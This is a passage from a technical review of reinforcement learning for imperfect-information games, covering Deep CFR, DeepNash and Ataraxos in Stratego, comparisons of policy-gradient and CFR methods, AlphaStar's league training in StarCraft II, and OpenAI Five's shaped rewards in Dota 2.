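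Each player's memory holds 40 million decision points. Once it is full, new samples replace old ones at random, so that every sample collected so far is equally likely to remain. Equal odds matter because regret is a total over all iterations. When Brown and colleagues kept only the most recent samples, exploitability began to rise as soon as the memory filled. Another memory stores the policies, and a second network learns their average at the end, since only the average approaches equilibrium.

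The main test was flop hold'em, a form of limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round. The game has over a billion decision points, and the network had 98,948 parameters. The leading earlier method, neural fictitious self-play, trains one network to play a best response to the average of its past policies and another to imitate that average. It reached an exploitability of 47 mbb/g, counting both seats together, while Deep CFR reached 37.

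In full limit hold'em, Deep CFR also played against tabular CFR solutions of hand-designed abstractions:

| Opponent | Deep CFR's margin (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Neural fictitious self-play | +43 ± 2 |
| Abstraction with 3.3 million buckets | +6 ± 2 |
| Abstraction with 33 million buckets | −6 ± 2 |
| Abstraction with 330 million buckets | −11 ± 2 |

Deep CFR therefore replaced a good deal of poker expertise with only a small loss of strength. But it still had to try every action at each of one player's decisions, which is practical only when there are few actions.

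### Stratego

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board, then the players take turns moving one piece. The opponent sees where a piece is but not its rank. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both and remove the weaker one. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag, often after hundreds of moves.

A Stratego player can arrange their pieces in about 1.4 × 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em. A public belief state like ReBeL's would need a probability for each arrangement. (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) gives 10⁶⁶, which matches the number of arrangements for both sides together.)

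Deep CFR also struggles with the length of the games, because trying every action over hundreds of moves is impossible. Some later versions sample a single action at each decision, but they have to correct for the actions they didn't sample by dividing by the probability of the path they took. If a player has made 100 moves, each with a probability of one half, the correction multiplies the result by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A few such samples would swamp all the others. Perolat and colleagues rejected regret-based networks partly for this reason and partly because they need an average policy. Storing that policy exactly takes a lot of memory, and approximating it with a network introduces errors.

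### DeepNash: a penalty that stops the cycling

Perolat's team at DeepMind trained DeepNash with a policy-gradient method. In this kind of method, a network outputs the probability of each action, and training makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected. DeepNash's network takes as input the board, what the game has revealed about each piece, and the last 40 moves. DeepNash doesn't search through future moves or calculate what the opponent's hidden pieces might be.

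When information is hidden, the latest policy in this kind of self-play tends to cycle, as it does in CFR. CFR relies on the average policy instead, while DeepNash uses regularized Nash dynamics to make the latest policy converge.

The method first changes the rewards. If player 1 chooses action *a* and player 2 chooses *b*, player 1 receives

*r*₁(*a*, *b*) − η log(π₁(*a*)/ρ₁(*a*)) + η log(π₂(*b*)/ρ₂(*b*))

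where π is a player's current policy, ρ is a fixed reference policy and η sets the size of the penalty. A player pays for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does. The payment goes to the opponent, so the game remains zero-sum.

Both players then learn in the changed game. The probability of each action grows or shrinks according to how its value *Q* compares with the average:

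dπ(*a*)/dτ = π(*a*) [*Q*(*a*) − Σ_b π(*b*)*Q*(*b*)]

Here τ is training time. The penalty makes the policies converge exponentially to a single fixed point instead of circling the equilibrium. That point is a compromise between the equilibrium and the reference policy, not an equilibrium of the original game, so the method makes it the new reference policy and starts again.

Perolat and colleagues' example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. In the example, η is 0.2 and both players start with a reference policy of 99.9% heads. Solving for each fixed point in turn gives:

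| Fixed point | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 26% |
| Second | 47% | 39% |
| Third | 48% | 50% |
| Fourth | 50% | 50% |

A larger penalty makes each round of learning more stable, but it also keeps the fixed point closer to the reference, so more rounds may be necessary. The proof of convergence covers these exact calculations. It does not cover a neural network learning from sampled games, which is what DeepNash was. (The Diplomacy programs Diplodocus and Cicero later used a similar penalty, with a model of human play as the reference.)

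DeepNash learned to bluff without any explicit model of the opponent's beliefs. In one game it used a Scout, a weak piece, to chase an enemy 8, as if the Scout were its strongest piece, the 10. The opponent sent its Spy, the one piece that can capture a 10 by attacking it, and lost the Spy to the Scout.

### How strong was DeepNash?

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked games against people on the website Gravon. It won 42 and reached third place in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings.

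Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, object that most strong players had left Gravon by then. The final 2022 ranking lists only 25 players. The opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, but these results support their view that DeepNash was an expert player but weaker than the best humans.

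### Ataraxos: sampling what cannot be listed

Their own program, Ataraxos, also learns by policy gradient with a penalty for differing from a reference policy. The reference policy for moves is fixed, and it picks a movable piece at random, then one of that piece's legal moves at random. The penalty and the size of the policy's update steps both start large and shrink during training. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the penalty too fast brought quick early gains, but then the policy became predictable and stopped improving.

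Ataraxos also brings back search. After self-play training, a separate belief network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, one at a time, from games in which their identities are known. During play, the program uses this network to sample possible arrangements. It tries each candidate move in these arrangements, plays on for up to 40 moves with its own policy, and averages the value network's estimates of the resulting positions. It then updates its policy for the current position in much the same way as in training, and picks a move from the updated policy.

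The samples assume that the opponent plays as Ataraxos would, which resembles the unsafe search described for Libratus. Penalties for moving far from the trained policy limit the damage. The tests with and without each part show how important this is:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 |
| Search as in the human match | 2,218 |
| Search with beliefs based on random play | 2,148 |
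| Search with no penalty for leaving the trained policy | 1,733 |

Search adds about 120 points, and it helps even with crude beliefs. The learned beliefs seem to add more, although the 95% intervals for the two versions overlap slightly. Without the penalty, the program plays far worse with search than without it, because the search exploits quirks of the program's own policy that other opponents don't share.

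Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, over three weeks. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer received $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. If the games were independent, an equally strong player would win at least 15 of the 16 games that weren't drawn about once in 3,900 matches. They weren't fully independent, because Niemeijer could adjust between games and knew that the program would not adapt, but that should have helped the human side. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

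Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games, compared with 163 million for Ataraxos. DeepMind declined a match between the two because DeepNash's code no longer runs.

### Seven methods on five games

Stratego is too large to calculate exploitability, so these matches can't show how close either program came to equilibrium. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) looked for games large enough to challenge a neural network but small enough to measure exploitability exactly. They chose a version of Liar's Dice and two versions each of hidden-move tic-tac-toe and three-by-three Hex, which differ in what happens when a player picks an occupied cell. The games have between 6 and 27 million decision points, and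 measuring a policy's exploitability takes about 30 to 90 seconds.

They compared seven methods. Three were general policy-gradient methods, including PPO, which is widely used outside game theory. The other four were neural fictitious self-play, DeepNash's regularized Nash dynamics, PSRO (which builds up a population of best responses) and ESCHER (a neural form of CFR). They tried 50 settings of each method on every game, with three runs per setting, then did ten new runs of each method's best five settings. The 7,000 runs took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

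None of the specialized methods outperformed the general ones. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game, while neural fictitious self-play and regularized Nash dynamics sometimes came close.

Rudolph and colleagues explain this result through a policy-gradient method called magnetic mirror descent, which chooses each new policy to maximize

E[*q*(*a*)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

The first term is the expected value of the action. KL measures how far apart two policies are, so the second term penalizes distance from a reference ρ and the third penalizes distance from the previous policy πₜ. PPO does something similar. It usually includes a bonus for randomness, which acts like the second term with a uniform reference policy, and it limits the size of each update. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that PPO looked weak in earlier comparisons partly because researchers used the small bonuses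 that suit single-player problems.

They stress that they haven't proved their hypothesis. Four of their five games are similar, they tested only one neural form of CFR, and every run stopped at 10 million steps, when the methods may still have been improving.

### Responses and later tests

Defenders of CFR do not appear to have published a direct rebuttal, but Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) make a partial one in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*. They note that earlier neural versions mostly imitated basic or Linear CFR, while the best tabular versions are much faster. Their own networks also imitate refinements such as resetting negative regrets to zero. They report faster convergence than other neural methods that learn from sampled games, and criticize policy-gradient methods for being sensitive to their settings.

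Two studies of takeover auctions support that criticism. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) finds that the latest policy in policy-gradient methods keeps cycling, so it scores these methods on their average policies. In *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026), one such method reached an exploitability of 0.0007, lower than CFR reached with the computation allowed. PPO averaged 0.031, but its results varied by about that much from run to run.

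The choice of reference policy also matters. A uniform reference pulls the program towards every action, including useless ones. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EMAgnet* with a version of rock-paper-scissors where players must walk across a grid to make their choice and forfeit if they don't arrive. With a uniform reference, the program either kept forfeiting or, once the pull towards the reference had weakened, nearly always made the same choice. Using a moving average of the program's own network as the reference avoided both problems. DeepNash's moving reference was therefore a useful idea, even though its full method did poorly in Rudolph and colleagues' tests.

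Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, improved PPO. PPO judges an action partly by what happens later, so random later choices add noise. In a single-player problem the noise fades as the policy becomes less random, but a good poker policy stays random, so the noise persists. Their version averages over the possible later actions instead of relying on the sampled one. It reduced exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned alternatives. In two-player no-limit hold'em it beat Slumbot by 33 ± 19 mbb/g over a million hands, without CFR or search, though they say this is not a decisive win.

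### Did poker require CFR?

Historically, CFR was the method that worked, and in 2018 Deep CFR beat the leading neural alternative. But the early comparisons may not have included a well-tuned policy-gradient method, so they don't show that one would have failed.

In theory, the goal in a two-player zero-sum game is a policy close to equilibrium, and CFR is only one way to find it. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method can approach an equilibrium of a hidden-information game that includes a penalty like DeepNash's. The proof guarantees that some policy produced during training is close, though not necessarily the last one. CFR still has the stronger guarantee when its tables fit in memory. The advantage shrinks once networks replace the tables,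 because Deep CFR's error bound grows with the number of decision points and so gives little assurance in a large game. PPO with a neural network has no general convergence proof.

The choice of method now depends on the game. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, expect tabular methods to do better wherever a game is small enough for them. Rudolph and colleagues used a tabular form of CFR to compute the near-equilibrium policies in their comparison. In no-limit hold'em, Supremus beat Slumbot by far more than any policy-gradient program described here did. Kubíček and colleagues' program roughly drew with Slumbot.

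Some of the people who developed the CFR programs now use policy gradients too, including Sandholm, who co-created Libratus, and Lisý and Martin Schmid, who worked on DeepStack. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used policy gradients to train a program for Generals.io, a strategy game with hidden territory, in seven days on four graphics cards. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

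## AlphaStar: human replays and a league of opponents in StarCraft II

Unlike the poker and Stratego programs, AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, first learned by imitating people, using 971,000 recorded games. It then improved by playing a growing league of opponents, many of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the highest rank on the game's official server. It didn't search during play, so it used its value function only in training.

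### What StarCraft II changes

In a standard match, two players each choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, then gathers resources, constructs buildings and trains an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. The game is zero-sum, so an equilibrium policy would be safe, as in two-player poker.

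StarCraft II lacks most of the other conveniences of chess and Go. Players see only what their own units can see, so they have to send scouts to find out what the opponent is building. They also act simultaneously and in real time. A typical game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. At each step a player chooses what to do, which units should do it and where, and AlphaStar also chooses when to look at the game again. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of possible choices at about 10²⁶ per step, whereas a Go player has around 250.

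The game's designers also balanced the units so that no single army is best. One type of army beats a second, which beats a third, which beats the first.

### Why random exploration fails

AlphaStar's main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given at the end of the game. A program that starts with random play has to find a winning plan by chance before it can learn that the plan is good. If a plan took 20 correct choices, and random play made each one with a probability of 10%, the plan would succeed once in 10²⁰ games.

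A related problem is that a program with one way of winning has trouble learning another. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. Building aircraft would help only if the program also knew how to use them. Until then, every attempt at aircraft makes its results worse, so training pushes it back towards ground units.

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which describes Tencent's replication of AlphaStar, illustrates the same difficulty with an example from the Zerg race. Hydralisks are good against flying Mutalisks, but a player can train them only after building a Hydralisk Den, which requires a Lair. A person learns this by reading the instructions, but a program may build a Lair only once in thousands of steps and needs a huge number of games to learn that this choice mattered.

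*StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game's research interface, found that standard learning programs could not beat even the easiest built-in opponent in the full game.

### Three uses of human games

DeepMind addressed this by starting with imitation. It trained a network for each race to predict the human's next action in replays from players in the top 22%. Further training on 16,000 wins by very strong players raised the win rate against the built-in Elite opponent from 87% to 96% in Protoss-versus-Protoss games. Before any self-play, these networks ranked above 84% of human players on average.

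Self-play could easily have erased this knowledge, so training also penalized AlphaStar whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. The penalty resembles DeepNash's, but AlphaStar's reference policy is a fixed model of human play.

The remaining use of human games relied on a summary of one player's strategy, which Vinyals and colleagues call *z*. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, along with the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. In training, a main agent (one of the programs meant to play people) often received a *z* from a randomly chosen human game and earned extra reward for following it. For the opening, the reward depended on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the agent's list of units and buildings into the human player's. This kept the agent practising strategies it would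 otherwise have dropped, such as early aircraft. Against people, AlphaStar received no *z* and chose its own strategy.

Vinyals and colleagues tested these uses of human data in a smaller experiment, with one map, only Protoss and no exploiters. The ratings are on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0:

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
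| Self-play starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human-like play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the strategy summary *z* as well | 1,540 |

The program without human data was weaker than the built-in "very easy" opponent, which scored 418. The built-in Elite opponent scored 603. A good starting point was not enough, because self-play added only 84 points to imitation until the penalty kept the program close to human strategies. With all three uses of human data, self-play added about 600 points.

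These runs stopped at 10 billion steps, equivalent to a little over two days of AlphaStar's 44-day league training. The experiment therefore shows that human data made a very large difference early on, but it doesn't show that self-play alone would have failed with far more training.

### Self-play that chases its own tail

Human data kept many strategies available, but AlphaStar still had to learn to beat all of them at once. Plain self-play, in which each new version learns to beat the previous one, is poorly suited to this. DeepMind's 2019 paper announcing the Grandmaster result describes such a program as "chasing its tail".

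In the earlier game of rock-paper-scissors with double stakes on scissors, suppose the first version always plays rock. The second learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each new version wins every game against the one before, so training seems to be going well, yet the fourth version is identical to the first and loses to the second. Drawing a past version at random wouldn't help much either, because that amounts to playing each move a third of the time, which loses on average to constant rock.

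Fictitious self-play instead trains each new version against an equal mixture of all earlier ones. When two moves are equally good, the program switches to the new one. The sequence starts rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, rock. Of the first 15 versions, six play rock, seven paper and two scissors. The best response to that mixture wins only 0.13 points per game, and over time the mixture approaches the equilibrium of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors.

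In StarCraft, fictitious self-play wastes many games on old opponents that the program already beats nearly every time. It can also leave a rare but serious weakness uncorrected. A program that always beats 99 opponents and always loses to the hundredth wins 99% of its games, and only one game in 100 gives it a chance to fix the problem.

### The league

AlphaStar therefore chose opponents according to how hard they were to beat. If *x* is an agent's win rate against an opponent, the agent meets that opponent with a probability proportional to

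*f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)ᵖ

where a larger *p* concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. Suppose there are three opponents, which the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. With *p* = 1, it plays them in 7%, 33% and 60% of its games. With *p* = 2, the hardest opponent gets 76%. An agent that would learn little from constant defeats can use *x*(1 − *x*) instead, which favors opponents of about its own strength and gives 21%, 58% and 21%.

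The league trained 12 agents at once, all of which started from imitation networks. Each regularly saved a frozen copy of itself as a new opponent, and the league eventually contained almost 900 players. The agents had different jobs:

- **Main agents**, one per race, were the programs that would play people. They spent 35% of their games on the latest main agents and 50% on all past players, weighted by difficulty. The other 15% went to past main exploiters and to old main agents that they had forgotten how to beat. They never restarted.
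- **Main exploiters**, also one per race, trained to beat the current main agents. One that was losing too often practised against their older versions first. After beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or running out of time, it saved a copy and restarted from the imitation network.
- **League exploiters**, two per race, looked for strategies that beat the entire league. After saving a copy, they restarted with a probability of 25%.

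An exploiter only needs to beat the current main agent, even with a surprise attack that would fail against other opponents, because the main agent then has to learn a defense. Restarting the exploiter makes it search for a different weakness. The drawback is that three quarters of the league's computing power went to agents that would never play a person.

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in the same small setting as before, without exploiters. The last column gives an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training:

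| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half weighted past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained by plain self-play were nearly as strong on average as those trained with the mixture, but they lost the ability to beat some of their earlier versions. Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Some of the test opponents came from the full league, which may have favored agents trained in a similar league. The league still seems to have helped, though much less than human data did.

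The full league also contained many cycles of three players, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each at least 70% of the time. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so their training doesn't seem to have gone in circles.

### A value function that sees both sides

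AlphaZero and the later poker programs use the value function during search to evaluate future positions. AlphaStar's policy network picks actions directly, which Vinyals and colleagues say avoids the need for an accurate model of what happens next. AlphaStar's value function was used to help train the policy.

Like DeepNash, AlphaStar learned by a policy-gradient method, comparing results with its value function's predictions. During training, the value function received the opponent's observations as well as the player's own, so it had information the policy did not.

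An example shows why this helps. Suppose the opponent has secretly built a large army in half of all games, and the player wins 10% of games against the army and 90% without it. A value function limited to what the player can see predicts a result of 0, so every action in a won game gets a credit of +1 and every action in a lost game gets −1. Most of that credit reflects whether the army was there, which has nothing to do with the player's choices. A value function that includes the army in its input predicts −0.8 when the army exists and +0.8 when it doesn't. A win against an opponent without the army then earns a credit of 0.2, and the average squared credit across all games falls from 1 to 0.36.

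Subtracting the expectation doesn't change which actions training favors on average, because the expectation doesn't depend on the action the player picks. It only removes noise. The policy still sees just its own side, so AlphaStar gained no hidden information in actual games, where it didn't use the value function at all. (It could not have searched with this value function during a match anyway, because it wouldn't have had the opponent's observations to feed into it.)

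The value function also kept later blunders from reducing the credit given to earlier good moves. One of AlphaStar's update rules used the actual results of the game only while the player's actions did at least as well as expected. When an action did worse, it used the value estimate instead.

Vinyals and colleagues trained agents against a fixed set of opponents to measure these effects without the complications of a league. Agents won 82% of their games on average when their value function received information about both sides, and 22% when it received information about only one. Without the rule about later blunders, the 82% win rate fell to 73%.

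In *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) find that most of the programs they reviewed also trained with shared or hidden information and then played using only their own observations.

### The first matches and the argument about speed

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0, first Dario Wünsch (TLO) and, a week later, Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). Wünsch played Protoss, which is not his usual race. DeepMind kept the results secret until January 24, 2019, when Komincz played one more game on a live broadcast and won.

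The version that won all ten games could play only Protoss against Protoss, on one map. It could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. The version that lost the live game had to use a camera, but it had also trained for only seven days.

Many players complained that AlphaStar had won through inhuman speed. DeepMind's first announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), reported that the agent averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch, and credited its victories to better decisions. DeepMind later added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

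A player's average action rate doesn't show what the actions were for. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2019) examined the replays. Komincz's fastest five seconds in one game came early, when he was switching between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's came in the middle of a decisive battle, and almost all of its actions were useful.

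Korzekwa found that professionals playing each other usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat and never clearly exceeded 450. On six occasions, AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds, with perfect accuracy. Korzekwa concluded that speed was probably the main reason AlphaStar won, but that the question is harder to settle than many critics thought.

DeepMind then set tighter limits for the final AlphaStar, which had to use the in-game camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. The game's own counter can count one of these actions as up to three, so the limit is less strict than it sounds. The program also took about 110 milliseconds to respond to each observation and averaged 370 milliseconds between observations. Wünsch, by then a co-author of the paper, said its control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman.

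Vinyals and colleagues also varied the speed limit in their small test setting. Halving it lowered the rating only from 1,540 to 1,536, which suggests that the final AlphaStar did not depend on playing right at its limit, although the opponents in the test were other programs. Removing the limit lowered the rating to 1,392, perhaps because the agents then spent their training on fine control instead of strategy.

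### Anonymous games against the public

In the main evaluation, AlphaStar played on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service, under anonymous accounts. Its opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but didn't know when they were facing it. Each race played 30 games in the final round:

| Race | Rating | Share of ranked players below it | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 of 30 |
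| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 of 30 |

The often-quoted figure of 99.8% is thus about right for AlphaStar's weakest race. It was compared with roughly 90,000 active players on the European server, so about 60 people ranked above its Protoss and about 200 above its Zerg. Wünsch's rating was about 6,335, higher than AlphaStar's with any of the three races. AlphaStar was an extremely strong player, but this evaluation does not show that it was better than the best professionals.

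Much of this strength came from self-play in the league. The imitation networks had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of players. AlphaStar was in the top 0.5% after 27 days in the league, and in the top 0.15% on average after 44 days.

Because the games were anonymous, people also could not study AlphaStar and attack its weaknesses repeatedly, as the professionals could against Libratus. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Komincz said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

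### Do StarCraft programs need human data?

Later StarCraft programs mostly tried to match AlphaStar with less computing power. Tencent's TStarBot-X generated training data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. Its developers, Han and colleagues, first copied AlphaStar's league on a smaller scale, but the main agent kept settling on one of two early attacks within a few days. Their exploiters restarted from a weaker imitation network and had too little time to catch up with the main agent.

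They partly made up for this by using more human knowledge. They trained six extra imitation networks on games featuring a particular unit or strategy, and used them as starting points for exploiters. They also wrote a few rules by hand, such as building a Lair after seeing the opponent do so. After 57 days of training, TStarBot-X beat two Master-league players (one level below Grandmaster) 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1. It played only Zerg, on one map and without a camera limit.

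Their experiments also suggest that staying close to human play can slow a program's improvement. Because their imitation network was fairly weak, they added a penalty that kept the main agent's play close to that of its own recent versions during the first four minutes of a game. The agent then improved much faster.

Other work further reduced the computation required. *SCC* (2020) reports wins over Grandmasters and top professionals with about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, gave exploiters specific goals and trained agents to model their opponents. They report training a stronger program than AlphaStar with a small fraction of its resources. These results show that AlphaStar's league was inefficient, but they don't test whether a program needs human games.

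Smaller projects have also used human knowledge. In *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, Liu, Pang and colleagues extracted common action sequences from expert games and let their program choose among them, which cut the number of options to about a tenth.

Huang and Xiao (2026) took a different approach in *Compiled Agency*, giving AI coding agents a description of StarCraft II, access to its raw interface and an empty file, but no replays. The agents wrote and tested ordinary programs that played without further help from the AI model. In three attempts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced programs that won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against the strongest built-in opponent, which cheats. The programs from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, won none at that level.

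These programs got past the exploration problem without replays, but that doesn't show human knowledge is unnecessary, because language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about strategy games. Built-in opponents are also much weaker than Grandmasters. AlphaStar's imitation network beat the built-in Elite opponent in 96% of games, yet 16% of human players ranked above it.

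None of the StarCraft programs described here reached expert level starting from random play. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without human replays by using rewards for intermediate progress, which is the best evidence that a long game with hidden information doesn't always require them.

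## OpenAI Five: shaped rewards and long horizons in Dota 2

OpenAI built OpenAI Five for the team game Dota 2 at about the same time as AlphaStar was developed. It started from random play, whereas AlphaStar began by imitating people, and it beat the world champions in April 2019. Instead of replays of human games, its designers used shaped rewards, which are extra rewards for events thought to lead to winning, such as earning gold or destroying a tower. They also had to make training account for the consequences of actions many minutes later.

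### The game and the restrictions

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities, and computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base. Killing creeps and enemy heroes earns gold, which buys items, and experience, which improves abilities. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings.

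A Dota 2 game runs at 30 frames a second for about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action for each hero every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times a game. It chose from an average of 8,000 to 80,000 available actions, depending on the hero (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules determined which items to buy, which abilities to improve and how to move the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. Berner and colleagues think learned control would eventually have done better, but the program was already beating the best humans without it.

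The program received the game state as about 16,000 numbers instead of a picture. It therefore had every visible unit's health and position at once, while a person has to click around to find them. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for people in simple laboratory tests.

### Self-play without a league

A single network with 159 million parameters produced both the policy and the value estimate. Five copies of it, each with its own memory of the game so far, controlled the five heroes. OpenAI trained the network with PPO, a general policy-gradient method that later did well in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison. OpenAI Five did not search during play, and like AlphaStar, it used its value function only in training. Unlike AlphaStar's value function, OpenAI Five's did not see the opponent's hidden information.

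The latest version of OpenAI Five played itself in 80% of training games and past versions in the other 20%, so that it would not forget how to beat older strategies. Each past version had a score, and the latest version played those with higher scores more often. A past version's score fell when it lost and stayed the same when it won, so easy opponents appeared less and less often. OpenAI Five had no exploiters like those in AlphaStar's league.

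OpenAI got some of its variety from randomizing the game instead. In March 2017, an early program for one-on-one Dota beat other bots but played poorly against people. It started to beat people after its developers began randomly changing the heroes' health, speed and starting level in training. A similar change helped with Roshan, a powerful monster that gives a valuable reward when killed. Early versions always lost to Roshan and learned to stay away, so later versions kept avoiding him even when they were strong enough to win. Setting Roshan's health at random, sometimes close to zero, made the first wins much easier.

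### What the reward paid for

Besides winning, the reward covered 20 other kinds of event. These are some of the weights:

| Event | Reward | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | +6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outer tower | +2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | +0.6 | The hero who gained it |
| Gaining 100 experience points | +0.2 | The hero who gained them |
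| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who made the kill |

A kill carries a penalty because it also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the designers thought the total reward would otherwise be too high. The reward for health follows a curve, so losing the last tenth of a hero's health lowers the reward by 0.44, while losing the first tenth lowers it by 0.10.

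OpenAI then adjusted these amounts in two ways. First, it subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward. OpenAI (2018) explained that this keeps the two sides from finding situations that benefit both. If all ten heroes each collected 100 gold, each would earn a reward of 0.6 before the subtraction and nothing after it. Without this step, the shaped reward would have turned Dota 2, a zero-sum game, into a general-sum one.

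The other adjustment multiplied all rewards by 0.6 for every ten minutes of game time, except the reward for winning. Without it, training would have concentrated on the end of the game, when heroes have grown more powerful and there are far more gold and kills than at the beginning. An outer tower was worth 1.35 after ten minutes and 0.29 after 40, while a win was always worth 5.

Some shaped rewards provably leave the best policy unchanged. They are based on changes in a score assigned to each situation, so a player who gains reward by reaching a good situation loses it on leaving. OpenAI Five's reward followed this idea only loosely. For example, a hero that lost gold kept the reward for having gained it. A program could therefore, in principle, raise its reward without becoming more likely to win.

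Berner and colleagues found a small case of this mismatch. While investigating a bug, a team member replaced 128 of the network's learned parameters with zeros, and the altered program won about 55% of its games against the original. Its shaped reward had barely changed, which they think is why training had not produced the improvement.

### Team spirit

With five heroes on a side, training also has to work out whose actions deserve the credit. OpenAI controlled this with a number τ between 0 and 1, which it called team spirit. If a hero's own reward is ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

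*r*ᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero earns 5 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 1. With τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 and each teammate receives 0.3, so the total is still 5. With τ = 0, the first hero keeps all 5, and with τ = 1, each hero receives 1.

Only τ = 1 matches the real aim, since a team wins or loses together. But at that setting each hero receives a fifth of everyone's rewards, which early in training is a noisy signal, mostly about what other heroes did. In small tests, τ = 0 worked best at the very start of training and 0.5 worked best somewhat later. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 while training OpenAI Five.

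In a later training run, performance fell when heroes could buy the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that its owner drops on death and anyone can then pick up. The original run had introduced the item only after team spirit reached 1, and that order may have mattered. Berner and colleagues suspect that an item changing hands makes individual rewards too erratic for the value function to predict.

### How far ahead rewards count

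Training gives less weight to later rewards. Each decision multiplies the weight of everything after it by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. Berner and colleagues convert this into a horizon in game time:

*H* = *T* / (1 − γ)

where *T* is the time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes. A reward that far away counts for about 37% of its full value, and the weight keeps shrinking exponentially after that:

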